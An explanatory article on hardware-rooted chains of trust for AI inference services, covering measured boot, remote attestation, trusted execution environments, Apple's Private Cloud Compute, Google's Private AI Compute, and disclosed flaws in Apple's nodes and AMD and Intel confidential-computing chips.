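# Hardware-rooted trust for AI: what it would take to verify the chips, operators and software behind an AI service

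## What a chain of trust is and why AI services would need one

A hardware-rooted chain of trust is a way to find out what software a distant computer runs without relying on its owner's claims. It starts from a *root of trust*, usually a secret key and a small program that the manufacturer fixes in a chip. No lower layer checks this root. The program checks or records the next piece of software before starting it, and each piece does the same for the next, up through the firmware (the low-level code that starts the hardware), the operating system and the applications. The chip can then sign a summary of the sequence so that someone elsewhere can inspect it. The method is more than twenty years old, but its use for AI services is newer. It addresses the problem that most people who use a large AI model send their text to somebody else's machine and cannot see what happens to it there.

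Providers usually answer privacy concerns with a promise, called "zero data retention" (ZDR), not to store a customer's prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) commits the company to keeping neither once it has processed a request. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines the term as no storage "for any period of time". OpenRouter passes requests on to many inference providers, the firms that run the models, and customers can restrict their requests to endpoints (a provider's point of access to one model) with a ZDR policy. But a customer cannot tell from the reply whether the server also wrote the prompt to a disk.

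### The reports of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of what AI providers do with prompts. It had seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are planted secrets with no legitimate use, and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt carried its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, so any use of a key showed that someone had read that particular prompt (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew of the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and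 tested some of the keys within hours. In the other two, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the incidents on anoni.net. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker already has access to the provider's systems.

Some leaks did not require an intruder. On resale marketplaces, where the lowest bidder takes each request, a seller could read and keep prompts just by switching on request logs. One Chinese AI lab's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". On 24 November, in reply to OpenRouter's findings, the developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and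 had automatically opened some of the links. MiniMax has since disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it confirmed. It found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties in the requests it examined.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints. OpenRouter removed some of those endpoints only as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of broken promises. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

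A contract gave little protection either. Notion, which makes workspace software, used the inference provider Fireworks AI for some of its AI features, under a contract that required Fireworks to retain nothing. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks reported that real customer data might be involved, and the final data set contained transcripts of Notion AI chats. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, quotes Notion as saying it learned that Fireworks had retained the data "during our investigation" of the breach.

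Canary tokens expose a leak only if someone uses the planted keys or opens the planted links. A provider could store every prompt for years without triggering them, so a test that detects nothing does not rule this out. A customer who wants assurance before sending anything needs evidence about the machine itself.

### Chip, operator and software

A customer who sends a prompt depends on the chip and its maker, because the chip holds the keys and enforces the barriers that everything above it relies on. The customer also depends on the operator, the company that houses and runs the machines. An intruder with an administrator's password has the operator's powers, so a hacked operator is about as dangerous to the customer as a dishonest one. More than one company may be in this position. The anoni.net digest, following Dragos, notes that requests through an aggregator often pass through several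 intermediaries, each able to read the full prompt and response.

Then there is the software stack, which consists of the firmware, the operating system, the program that serves the model, and the model itself. In MiniMax's case, the problem was in this stack and didn't require a break-in. The monitoring software did what the company had built it to do, which conflicted with the privacy setting on the request.

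"Trust is a choice one makes about another system," write Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, whereas trustworthiness is a quality of the system that may inform the choice. Notion trusted Fireworks to discard data, but Fireworks was not trustworthy on that point. Security engineers also call a component "trusted" if its failure would break the security claim, whether or not anyone has grounds for confidence in it. A chain of trust leaves some components trusted in this sense, but it can reduce their number and give the customer some grounds for judging those that remain.

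### Measured boot

The lowest part of the chain uses *measured boot*. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of code or configuration. The hash is a short, fixed-length number calculated from the whole file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before running it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel can measure the applications.

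Each measurement goes into a protected register in the hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. Until the machine restarts, it can only *extend* the register, which means replacing its content according to one rule:

new register = hash(old register ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Let the "hash" be the remainder after dividing the joined four-digit number by 97, and let the register start at 00. If the approved bootloader has the measurement 41, the register becomes 0041 mod 97, which is 41. An approved kernel with measurement 17 then gives 4117 mod 97, or 43, and serving software with measurement 58 gives 4358 mod 97, or 90. Now suppose someone alters the kernel, changing its measurement to 18.

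| Component | Approved measurement | Register after it | Measurement with altered kernel | Register after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Kernel | 17 | 43 | 18 | 44 |
| Serving software | 58 | 90 | 58 | 93 |

The bootloader and serving software are the same in both cases, but the final value is 93 instead of 90. Order also affects the result, so swapping the approved kernel and serving software would give 75. The altered kernel cannot erase its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran.

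An attacker who has altered the kernel could defeat the toy hash by also swapping in serving software with the measurement 55, because 4455 mod 97 is 90 again. Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 are designed to make finding such a compensating value computationally infeasible. In practice the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. Someone who receives the log can repeat the calculation to check that it ends at the register's value, then compare the measurements with the approved list to see which component changed.

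Measured boot does not prevent altered code from running. The altered kernel in the example still starts, and only the value in the register differs. A related technique, secure boot, has each stage check a signature on the next and refuse to start code that fails. Many machines use both. Measurement also records code only as it was just before it started, so if an attacker exploits a bug in the approved kernel an hour later, the register still holds the approved value.

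### Attestation

A remote customer can use the number in the register only if it reaches them in a form they can believe. *Attestation* is a statement of a machine's measurements, signed by a key rooted in hardware. In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues. RFC 9334 describes an architecture but does not prescribe a particular protocol.

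In that vocabulary, the *attester* is the machine that must prove itself, and it produces evidence. A *verifier* appraises the evidence and issues a result, which the *relying party* uses to decide whether to trust the machine. The *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce accurate evidence. For an AI service, the server would be the attester, the app on the customer's phone the relying party, and the chip maker the endorser. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to involve the verifier. In the "passport" arrangement, the server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" arrangement, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The phone app could also act as both relying party and verifier. If the operator controlled the verifier, the customer would again have to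 rely on the operator's word, which attestation should make unnecessary.

The signature shows that the evidence was signed with a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way. Anyone can make a key, so the endorser provides a certificate stating that this one belongs to a genuine chip of a certain type. Trust in the evidence then depends on how the key got into the chip. If the maker generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, the factory must keep it secret. If the chip generates the key internally, the maker must be sure to certify that key and not an attacker's. Birkholz and colleagues generally reserve the term "root of trust" for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists.

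A genuine signature doesn't show that an attestation is recent. An operator could record an attestation on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and replay the recording on Wednesday. To prevent this, the party checking the evidence first sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number used only once, and the attester must include it in what it signs. If the signed reply contains the correct nonce, the machine signed it after receiving the nonce. But the measurements it signed may be much older. A server that last restarted in March can sign a new statement in December about the software it loaded in March.

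The *reference value* is the measurement that approved software should produce, which is 90 in the toy example. Without it, the verifier has an authentic, fresh number but nothing to compare it with. For an AI service, the author of the software, who may well be the operator, will often publish the reference value. A match shows that the machine loaded the published program, but not whether that program keeps logs. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an approved application that returns the correct response while writing the prompt to storage outside the protected area. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and be able to confirm that it compiles to a program whose hash matches the reference value. A *reproducible build*, a way of compiling code so that anyone gets the same program bit for bit, makes this check possible.

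### Protected memory

Attestation does not hide the data on a server. An administrator could read customers' prompts from the server's memory even if the server reports its software accurately. This is easy in a cloud data centre, where customers' programs usually run in virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). The *hypervisor*, the program that divides up the hardware, ordinarily has access to all of them.

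A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that, within stated limits, prevents the rest of the machine from reading or altering a program's memory. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that no software can read, and blocks other programs from accessing that memory while it is in use. A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine running inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch and later signs a report containing that measurement. The report can also cover a public key whose private half exists only inside the protected memory. The customer's app checks the report and encrypts the prompt to that key before sending it, so the operator's network and storage carry only text that the operator cannot read. If the report did not cover the key, an operator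 could present a valid report from one machine and collect the prompts on another.

Designers intend this arrangement to keep out the operator's administrators, the hypervisor and host operating system, other customers on the same hardware, and any intruder who has taken over one of these. The attackers in the Dragos findings were in a position close to that of such an intruder. The arrangement does not keep out the chip maker or whoever wrote the software inside. The operator can always switch the machine off, and can usually see how much data passes and when. Encrypting memory gives some protection against people with physical access to the hardware, though a determined operator with that access can get further than vendors' diagrams tend to suggest. The main processor's TEE does not by itself extend to the separate AI chip that does most of a large model's calculations.

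The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. For a confidential virtual machine, it includes the processor and its firmware, the maker's handling of keys, the guest operating system, the serving software and the verifier. The benefit is that it no longer includes the hypervisor. It still includes a complete operating system, which lets existing software move into protection with few changes but can add real risk. Phala, which serves models from TEEs, is among the companies whose incident notices OpenRouter listed in November, and Kang reports that an attacker there could read inference requests while the TEE hardware worked as designed.

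### From the Trusted Platform Module to the cloud

The hardware for this arrived in stages, and its purpose changed over time. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to agree on a security component for personal computers. They produced the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small separate chip, which holds keys and the registers for measured boot. Other components take the measurements and send them to the TPM. A company could use TPMs, for example, to admit only healthy laptops to its network, though critics objected early on that such a chip could also be used against the computer's owner. The TPM did not hide a running program's memory.

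Intel's SGX, which reached the market in 2015, let a programmer seal off part of an application as an "enclave" that even the operating system could not read. The first versions offered only about 128 megabytes of protected memory and required developers to restructure their programs, so they could not run a large language model. AMD's SEV, introduced in 2017, instead encrypted a whole virtual machine. SEV-SNP followed in 2021 and added defences against a hypervisor that tampers with memory instead of just reading it, and Intel brought out TDX in 2023. By then cloud companies had begun to rent out such protection. Microsoft announced its confidential computing service in 2017, and Google offered confidential virtual machines in 2020. Organisations had mostly used the TPM to check their own computers, but a cloud customer has to check a computer that belongs to the provider, which has every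 opportunity to interfere with it.

### How the links combine

A customer's confidence in the result depends on every link. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six: the chip's design, the maker's handling of keys, the operator's physical care of the machine, the firmware, the software above it, and the reference values the verifier uses. If each link holds with probability 0.99 and they fail independently, the chance that all six hold is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, so the chain fails about one time in seventeen.

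One company may supply several links, so it is doubtful that they fail independently, but this assumption has little effect on the result. With six links at 0.99, the chain would hold with probability 0.99 if the links always failed together and 0.94 if no two ever did. A single weak link lowers the probability far more. With five links at 0.99 and one at 0.80, the chain holds with probability 0.76, and making the other five perfect would raise that only to 0.80.

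## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute: one company at every layer

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the cloud service behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers. It handles requests that are too demanding for the device. When Apple introduced PCC in 2024, the company supplied almost every part of it. Apple designed the chip, ran the servers, and wrote the operating system, the serving software and the code on the customer's phone that decides whether to trust the rest. PCC ran only on Apple's own chips until 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, as it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Google launched a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

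Both companies need these systems because an AI server has to read the text it works on. A messaging service can carry encrypted messages without reading them because it doesn't compute anything from them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that they did not scale to large language models. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), the security firm NCC Group's review of Google's service, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can manage.

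### From the phone to the server and back

When someone asks their phone to summarise a long email, software on the phone decides whether the small on-device model can handle the request. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered Apple's client software and found that proofreading stayed on the device while summarising an email went to the cloud. The device does not show the user which it has chosen, and Apple offers no setting that keeps all requests on the device.

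For a cloud request, the phone gets a set of available PCC servers, which Apple calls nodes, from Apple's load balancer, the system that spreads work across servers. Before sending the request, the phone checks that each node has a valid certificate and compares the node's attested measurements with a *transparency log*, a public, append-only list of approved software built so that outsiders can detect later changes. The log supplies the reference values, and the phone acts as both verifier and relying party. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, the phone then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it.

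The encrypted request travels through a relay that another company runs. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) names Cloudflare and Fastly among the relay operators. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. It forwards the request without the address, so Apple's gateway can identify the model the request needs but not the sender or the contents. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

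### Five requirements

Apple set five requirements for this design: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

*Stateless computation* means that a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs. The program that runs the model deletes a request's data when it finishes, and the node periodically recycles the program's memory. In case data is written to disk by mistake, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, creates a new random key for the data volume at every restart and never saves the old one, so anything written before the restart becomes unreadable. Until the node restarts, deletion depends on the software working correctly. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what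 it has read.

Apple wants Private Cloud Compute's guarantees to be enforceable, meaning that technical limits enforce them and people can analyse every component they depend on. Load balancers and gateways don't have the keys to decrypt requests, so nobody has to trust them with the contents. Secure boot and code signing let each node run only programs that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list of approved programs, and nothing can add to it while the node is running. Apple also used Swift, a language that prevents many common memory errors, to write the programs that receive and dispatch requests.

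*No privileged runtime access* concerns Apple's staff. Administrators of an ordinary cloud service can usually log in to a live server during an outage. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of PCC nodes. It also left out general-purpose logging, so the only logs and metrics that can leave a node are types specified and audited in advance.

*Non-targetability* means that an attacker cannot target one chosen person without attacking the system broadly. As a physical defence, Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it and arming a tamper switch, then checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might still get into a few servers, so it also tries to prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to them. It strips identifying details from requests and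 has the phone encrypt each one for only a small subset of servers.

As a hypothetical example, if there are 1,000 nodes and the phone encrypts each request for 10 of them at random, an attacker who controls one node could decrypt 1% of all requests. If one person sends 100 requests, the chance that the attacker could decrypt at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the attacker can't choose the victim, and often can't tell who the victim is unless the text reveals it.

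Apple still has to keep strangers from using the service for free, which would normally mean asking users to identify themselves. It avoids this with *blind signatures*, which let a server sign an access token without seeing it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but a toy version can use remainders after division by 33, with a public exponent of 3 and a secret exponent of 7. The phone wants a signature on the token 5, so it picks a random number, 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The server raises 7 to its secret exponent and returns the remainder, 28. This step turns the 2³ back into 2, so the phone divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The server received only 7 and returned only 28, so when the phone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14,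 Apple can confirm that it signed the token but can't tell for whom.

In PCC, the phone first proves that it is an eligible Apple device and receives a long-lived token. It then exchanges that token through the relay for batches of one-time tokens, and attaches one to each request.

The last requirement, *verifiable transparency*, is that security researchers can check all this and confirm that the software they inspect is the software Apple runs. The public log makes this possible. Without it, Apple could sign a special version of the software for a single node, and a phone could not detect it. Because phones accept only logged versions, a malicious release would have to go into the log, where it would stay. However, Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software itself. During that time a phone can accept a release that no outsider has read, so the log deters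 malicious releases more than it prevents them.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" and said it went beyond most other cloud AI applications of the time. Apple also publishes the compiled software of every production release, including the low-level firmware. Outsiders can run that software, with small changes, as a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac using Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the components whose source code the company has released, including the program on the user's device that enforces the check against the log and the program that filters a node's outgoing logs. According to SecurityWeek, Apple offers between $50,000 and $1 million for flaws that break the system's guarantees.

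Outsiders can also test the live service, with some effort. Dittmar and colleagues built a chat program that sent thousands of questions to PCC and found that earlier requests did not affect later answers. This is consistent with a stateless service, but a server could also store every prompt without using it in later replies.

Outsiders cannot rebuild the software, because Apple has released only part of the source code and its builds are not reproducible. Researchers therefore have to reverse-engineer compiled files from which Apple has removed the names of functions and variables. Both research groups showed that this is possible, but it is slow and it is easy to miss things.

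The running service can also differ from the published code. In Apple's source, a node checks the signature on the long-lived token, but Dittmar and colleagues blanked out the signature and still got an answer. Zhou and colleagues offer a likely explanation: the code has a setting, off by default, that ignores a failed check. Anyone reading the code therefore also needs to know how Apple has configured it. Dittmar's group also found that "one-time" tokens worked between two and five times, and that a node has enough information to link requests from the same device. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

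These weaknesses mostly concern who can use the service and do not by themselves expose anyone's prompts. The same is true of the attack Zhou and colleagues demonstrated, in which an attacker could use tokens stolen from one Mac on another at the victim's expense. Apple paid a bounty for that report and fixed the problem in macOS 26.2.

Hardware is much harder to check from outside. Researchers can't examine the full design of Apple's chip or open a production node, and the Virtual Research Environment only simulates one. For the hardware, Apple relies on a hired auditor. In *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines Apple's controls over the provisioning system for PCC from May 2025 to April 2026. The report is a SOC 3, a standard type that companies can release publicly. Apple issues a new one every quarter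 and states that the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves.

### CVE-2026-20685

In 2026 Drinor, a researcher working at the security company Sentry, used the Virtual Research Environment to find a flaw that defeated one of PCC's main protections. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, which was in the first program to run when a node starts. This program has full administrative rights, fetches the node's configuration and installs the rest of the system. It did not handle file paths safely, so someone who controlled the configuration could place their own files on the node. Apple had provided a function to validate that part of the configuration, but the function was empty in the published source code.

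The attack would have required more access than a stranger on the internet has. Apple's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, which appears in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), specifies "a privileged network position", and Drinor's demonstration assumed control of the configuration that the node receives at start-up. An intruder in Apple's data-centre network or a dishonest employee could have had such access, and PCC is supposed to withstand both.

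Drinor used the flaw to send the node's logs to an outside server. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs showed which app had made a request, the type of task, the lengths of the prompt and reply, and how quickly the node answered. They also contained request identifiers and data for grouping devices. The article does not list the text of prompts, but Apple had promised to keep information such as the requesting app and prompt length inside the node.

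A phone checking the node's attestation would not have detected the tampering. The node's measurements covered the approved software but not the files on its writable disk, and some of those files could change how the software behaved.

Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by validating the paths, and published the entry on 18 May 2026. It paid Drinor $150,000. The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). Drinor tested the flaw only in the research environment, not on Apple's production servers. Apple's short description of the fix mentions only path handling, so it isn't clear whether attestation now covers the writable files.

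The case counts in favour of Apple's approach to transparency. Someone outside the company obtained the real software, ran it on a Mac, found a flaw and was paid for reporting it. With an ordinary cloud service, that researcher could not have inspected the software. But the flawed program was also part of the software Apple had approved. Apple lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected, though this may only mean that it did not say when the flaw first appeared. While the flaw was present, phones correctly confirmed that the nodes' measurements matched the log, then sent their data to unsafe software. A public log helps only if someone examines the software listed in it, which in this case did not happen until well after launch.

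### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service does a similar job for Pixel phones. The Pixel 10 uses it for Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Google runs its models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips of its own design, which were not standard TEEs when the service launched. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief for the launch, describes a two-part system. Confidential virtual machines on AMD processors receive and route requests. The model runs on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which allows no remote login and which Google considers comparable to a typical TEE.

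A request from a Pixel phone also passes through a relay at Cloudflare or Fastly. It then reaches a frontend server in a confidential virtual machine, which forwards it to another server that picks a TPU machine. Another set of protected servers checks the reply against Google's content policies before it returns to the phone. The machines encrypt the traffic between them and check one another's credentials before passing anything on.

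Apple's and Google's designs differ most in who checks the attestation. An Apple device compares a node's measurements with a public log. In the Google system that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, the phone holds a public key and trusts any server that can use the matching private key. An internal Google service, Keystore, protects the private key. It decrypts data for a server only if that server has an authorisation from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the authorisation after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google's check of the attestation instead of verifying it itself.

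| Link | Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Private AI Compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors that receive and route requests inside the protected system | Apple | AMD |
| Chip that runs the model | Apple | Google |
| Data centres | Apple | Google |
| Serving software | Apple | Google |
| Check of measurements against reference values | User's device, using a public log | Google's internal systems |
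| Relay that hides the user's address | Outside companies | Outside companies |
| Server software open to the public | Every production release, part of the source code | Hashes only |

Google does not quite supply every layer, because of AMD's role. This was still true in November 2026, when TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google's first confidential TPU system also relied on AMD processors.

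### A hired audit compared with public inspection

Google hired NCC Group to review its system but did not open the software to the public at launch. Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between the spring and autumn of 2025. They read the full code of the frontend server and examined the relay, the encryption, the rules for administrators' access and the handling of crashes. Google excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps from the review.

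Anderson and colleagues report eleven findings, of which three were medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would have let an attacker overload part of the system. The third could expose who had sent a request. A phone has to get an anonymous token from Google shortly before it uses the service, so if only one phone does so in a given period, Google can guess that the next request came from that phone. Google answered that the service has too many users for this to work in practice, and the reviewers rated the attack as hard to carry out. They still considered it the most prominent privacy risk, because a lone insider could attempt it and would probably not be noticed.

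The reviewers' main conclusion is that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that outsiders should not get at the data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could make Borg Prime authorise a modified frontend server that sends a copy of everything elsewhere. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable because whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a way to extract data.

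That reasoning applies to Apple too. Apple certifies the keys of its own nodes, so it could in principle certify a key held outside any Secure Enclave and use it to sign approved measurements for a machine that runs something else. A phone would accept that machine, and the public log would show nothing unusual. The outside observer and the Ernst & Young audit make this harder to do unnoticed, but inspecting the published software would not reveal it. Apple's log still constrains the company in a way that Google's launch design did not, because Apple can't simply change the software on its certified nodes in secret. It would have to forge a machine's identity, which probably requires more people to take part.

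At launch, Google published a ledger with the hash of each application program that handles requests, and it updated the ledger before a program went into service. It did not publish the programs, so an outsider who saw a hash change could not tell whether Google had fixed a bug or started copying prompts. Anderson and colleagues found that a proper check required access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and auditors it admitted could do one. Even the auditors had to take some things on trust. To find out whether a crash would save a copy of the memory, including users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed the programs.

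Public inspection and a hired audit tend to catch different problems. NCC Group saw internal configuration and could question the engineers, which nobody can do with only a copy of Apple's software. The unchecked tokens and CVE-2026-20685 both showed how much configuration matters. But the client decides what a hired auditor examines and for how long, and the results describe the system as it was at that time. A researcher seeking a bounty can spend a year on any part of the published software and return to it at the next release. Public inspection therefore seems better for software, which anyone can copy exactly. Factories, data centres and staff procedures can't be copied, so an audit is about the best a company can offer for those. Apple uses both methods, and in 2025 Google had only the audit.

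Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. In September 2026 it published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and said that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*).

### A memory on the server

That announcement also changed what Google promises about the service. Private AI Compute had been stateless, like PCC, and erased everything when a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced persistent memory, which could, for instance, let a user start a conversation with an assistant on a phone and continue it on a laptop. Google describes such uses as possibilities and has not released them as features.

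Each user gets an encrypted database in Google's cloud, and only the user's own devices hold the keys. When the assistant needs the data, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected server. According to Pogorelec, the server decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again. Google says it can't read the stored data.

If the keys do stay on the devices, someone who steals the databases can't read them. But this promise is weaker than the earlier one to keep nothing after a task ends, which left nothing to steal. Privacy now depends on the encryption, and on the keys staying secret for as long as any copy of the data exists.

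A compromised server would also do more damage. Suppose someone sends 20 requests a day, and an attacker controls the server that handles one of them. In the stateless design, the attacker reads only that request, but with memory, the same request may unlock what the assistant has retained from the previous year's 7,300 or so requests. The database would probably hold selected context rather than full transcripts.

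Memory may also make it harder to hide who is asking. In the 2025 design, the servers could not link two requests from the same person, which Anderson and colleagues noted with approval. To use a stored memory, the system has to find a user's database each time they return, so some part of it must recognise returning users, even if it does not have their names.

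## AMD's root key and Intel's TDX module: flaws in the chip's own security

NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute did not cover the AMD processors that run Google's confidential virtual machines, so the reviewers had to assume that those processors protect memory and sign attestations as AMD intends. Two investigations published in 2026, one of AMD's chips and one of Intel's, each found a way for an operator to defeat the chip's protection. An update fixed the flaws in Intel's TDX. The problem in AMD's first SEV-SNP chips is worse, because an attacker who exploits it can forge the proof that a machine has received its updates.

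### A key that changes with the firmware

The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside each AMD server chip, manages the keys that encrypt confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. It runs its own firmware, and AMD issues a new version when someone finds a bug. A relying party therefore needs to know which version a machine runs. The report includes a version number, but an attacker who has taken over buggy firmware could put any number in the report.

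*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that in AMD's earlier SEV, each chip signed its reports with one permanent key. An attacker could install an old firmware version with a known bug, use the bug to copy the key, and then sign reports for any version. Installing new firmware afterwards did not help, because the key stayed the same.

With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key* (VCEK), a signing key that depends on the firmware version. Each chip holds a secret root seed in its fuses, which are microscopic switches that can change only once. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip reads the seed and blocks any further reading until the next power cycle. It then hashes the seed repeatedly and hands only the result to the firmware. Security versions run from 0 to 255, and the rule is:

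seed for version v = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

Here H is the hash function. The seed for version 12 takes 243 hashes, and the seed for version 10 takes 245. Firmware at version 12 can therefore get the version 10 seed by hashing its own seed twice more, but firmware at version 10 cannot get the version 12 seed, because reversing the hash function is computationally infeasible.

The chip repeats this procedure for each layer that AMD can update: the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware, and the microcode (low-level instructions inside the main processor cores). Each layer has its own version number, and each repetition starts from the previous one's result, so the final key depends on the whole combination of versions. AMD's key server issues a certificate for that chip and combination on request.

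AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older keys. According to the documentation of enclaive, a confidential computing company, this lets a machine carry secrets over from the previous version after an update. It also helps while certificates for the new version are not yet available. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that a machine may run the new firmware but still sign with the old version's key. The machine's attestation report lists the running version and the signing version separately, and a relying party should set a minimum for the signing version.

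Suppose version 10 has a serious bug that AMD fixes in version 12, and a relying party then accepts only version 12 or later. An operator who keeps version 10 and exploits the bug can forge reports for versions up to 10, but the relying party rejects all of them. An operator who obtained the root seed, however, could compute the key for every version, including those AMD has not released.

### The Milan root seed

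In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that software alone could extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They tested the attack on an EPYC 7413 in a commercially available server board. Other researchers had already obtained such seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, but they needed physical access to the server. AMD's security model covers malicious software on the host but excludes physical attacks, including later ones through memory hardware.

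The attacker needs full administrative control of the server and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. A customer who rents a virtual machine has neither. The operator has administrative control and can replace the firmware through the server's remote-management controller, without opening the case. An intruder who takes over the operator's administrative systems may be able to do the same. SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out both the operator and such an intruder.

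The attack combines two weaknesses. The first is a flaw in how the chip loads its firmware, which AMD disclosed in 2021 with few details. Shen and Qin were the first to turn it into a working attack, which they call MilanLaunchy. MilanLaunchy lets an attacker run their own code on the secure processor, provided the machine starts from old firmware. The second weakness is a missing hardware protection around the root seed, which BadFuse exploits.

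Each seed belongs to one chip, but an attacker may need only one. Whoever holds a seed can sign a report containing any firmware version, any software measurement and any public key. An app that accepts all genuine Milan chips would then encrypt a customer's prompt to the attacker's key, and the machine that receives the prompt could have no protection. The report includes the chip's identity number, but this helps only a relying party that already knows which chips to expect.

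AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips include an extra check that blocks the first weakness. Shen and Qin demonstrated the second only on Milan, so they didn't establish whether newer chips protect the seed properly. AMD doesn't publish how that protection works, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer it. Open root-of-trust designs are meant to avoid this difficulty.

### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then until 12 May, because the flaw also affected its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

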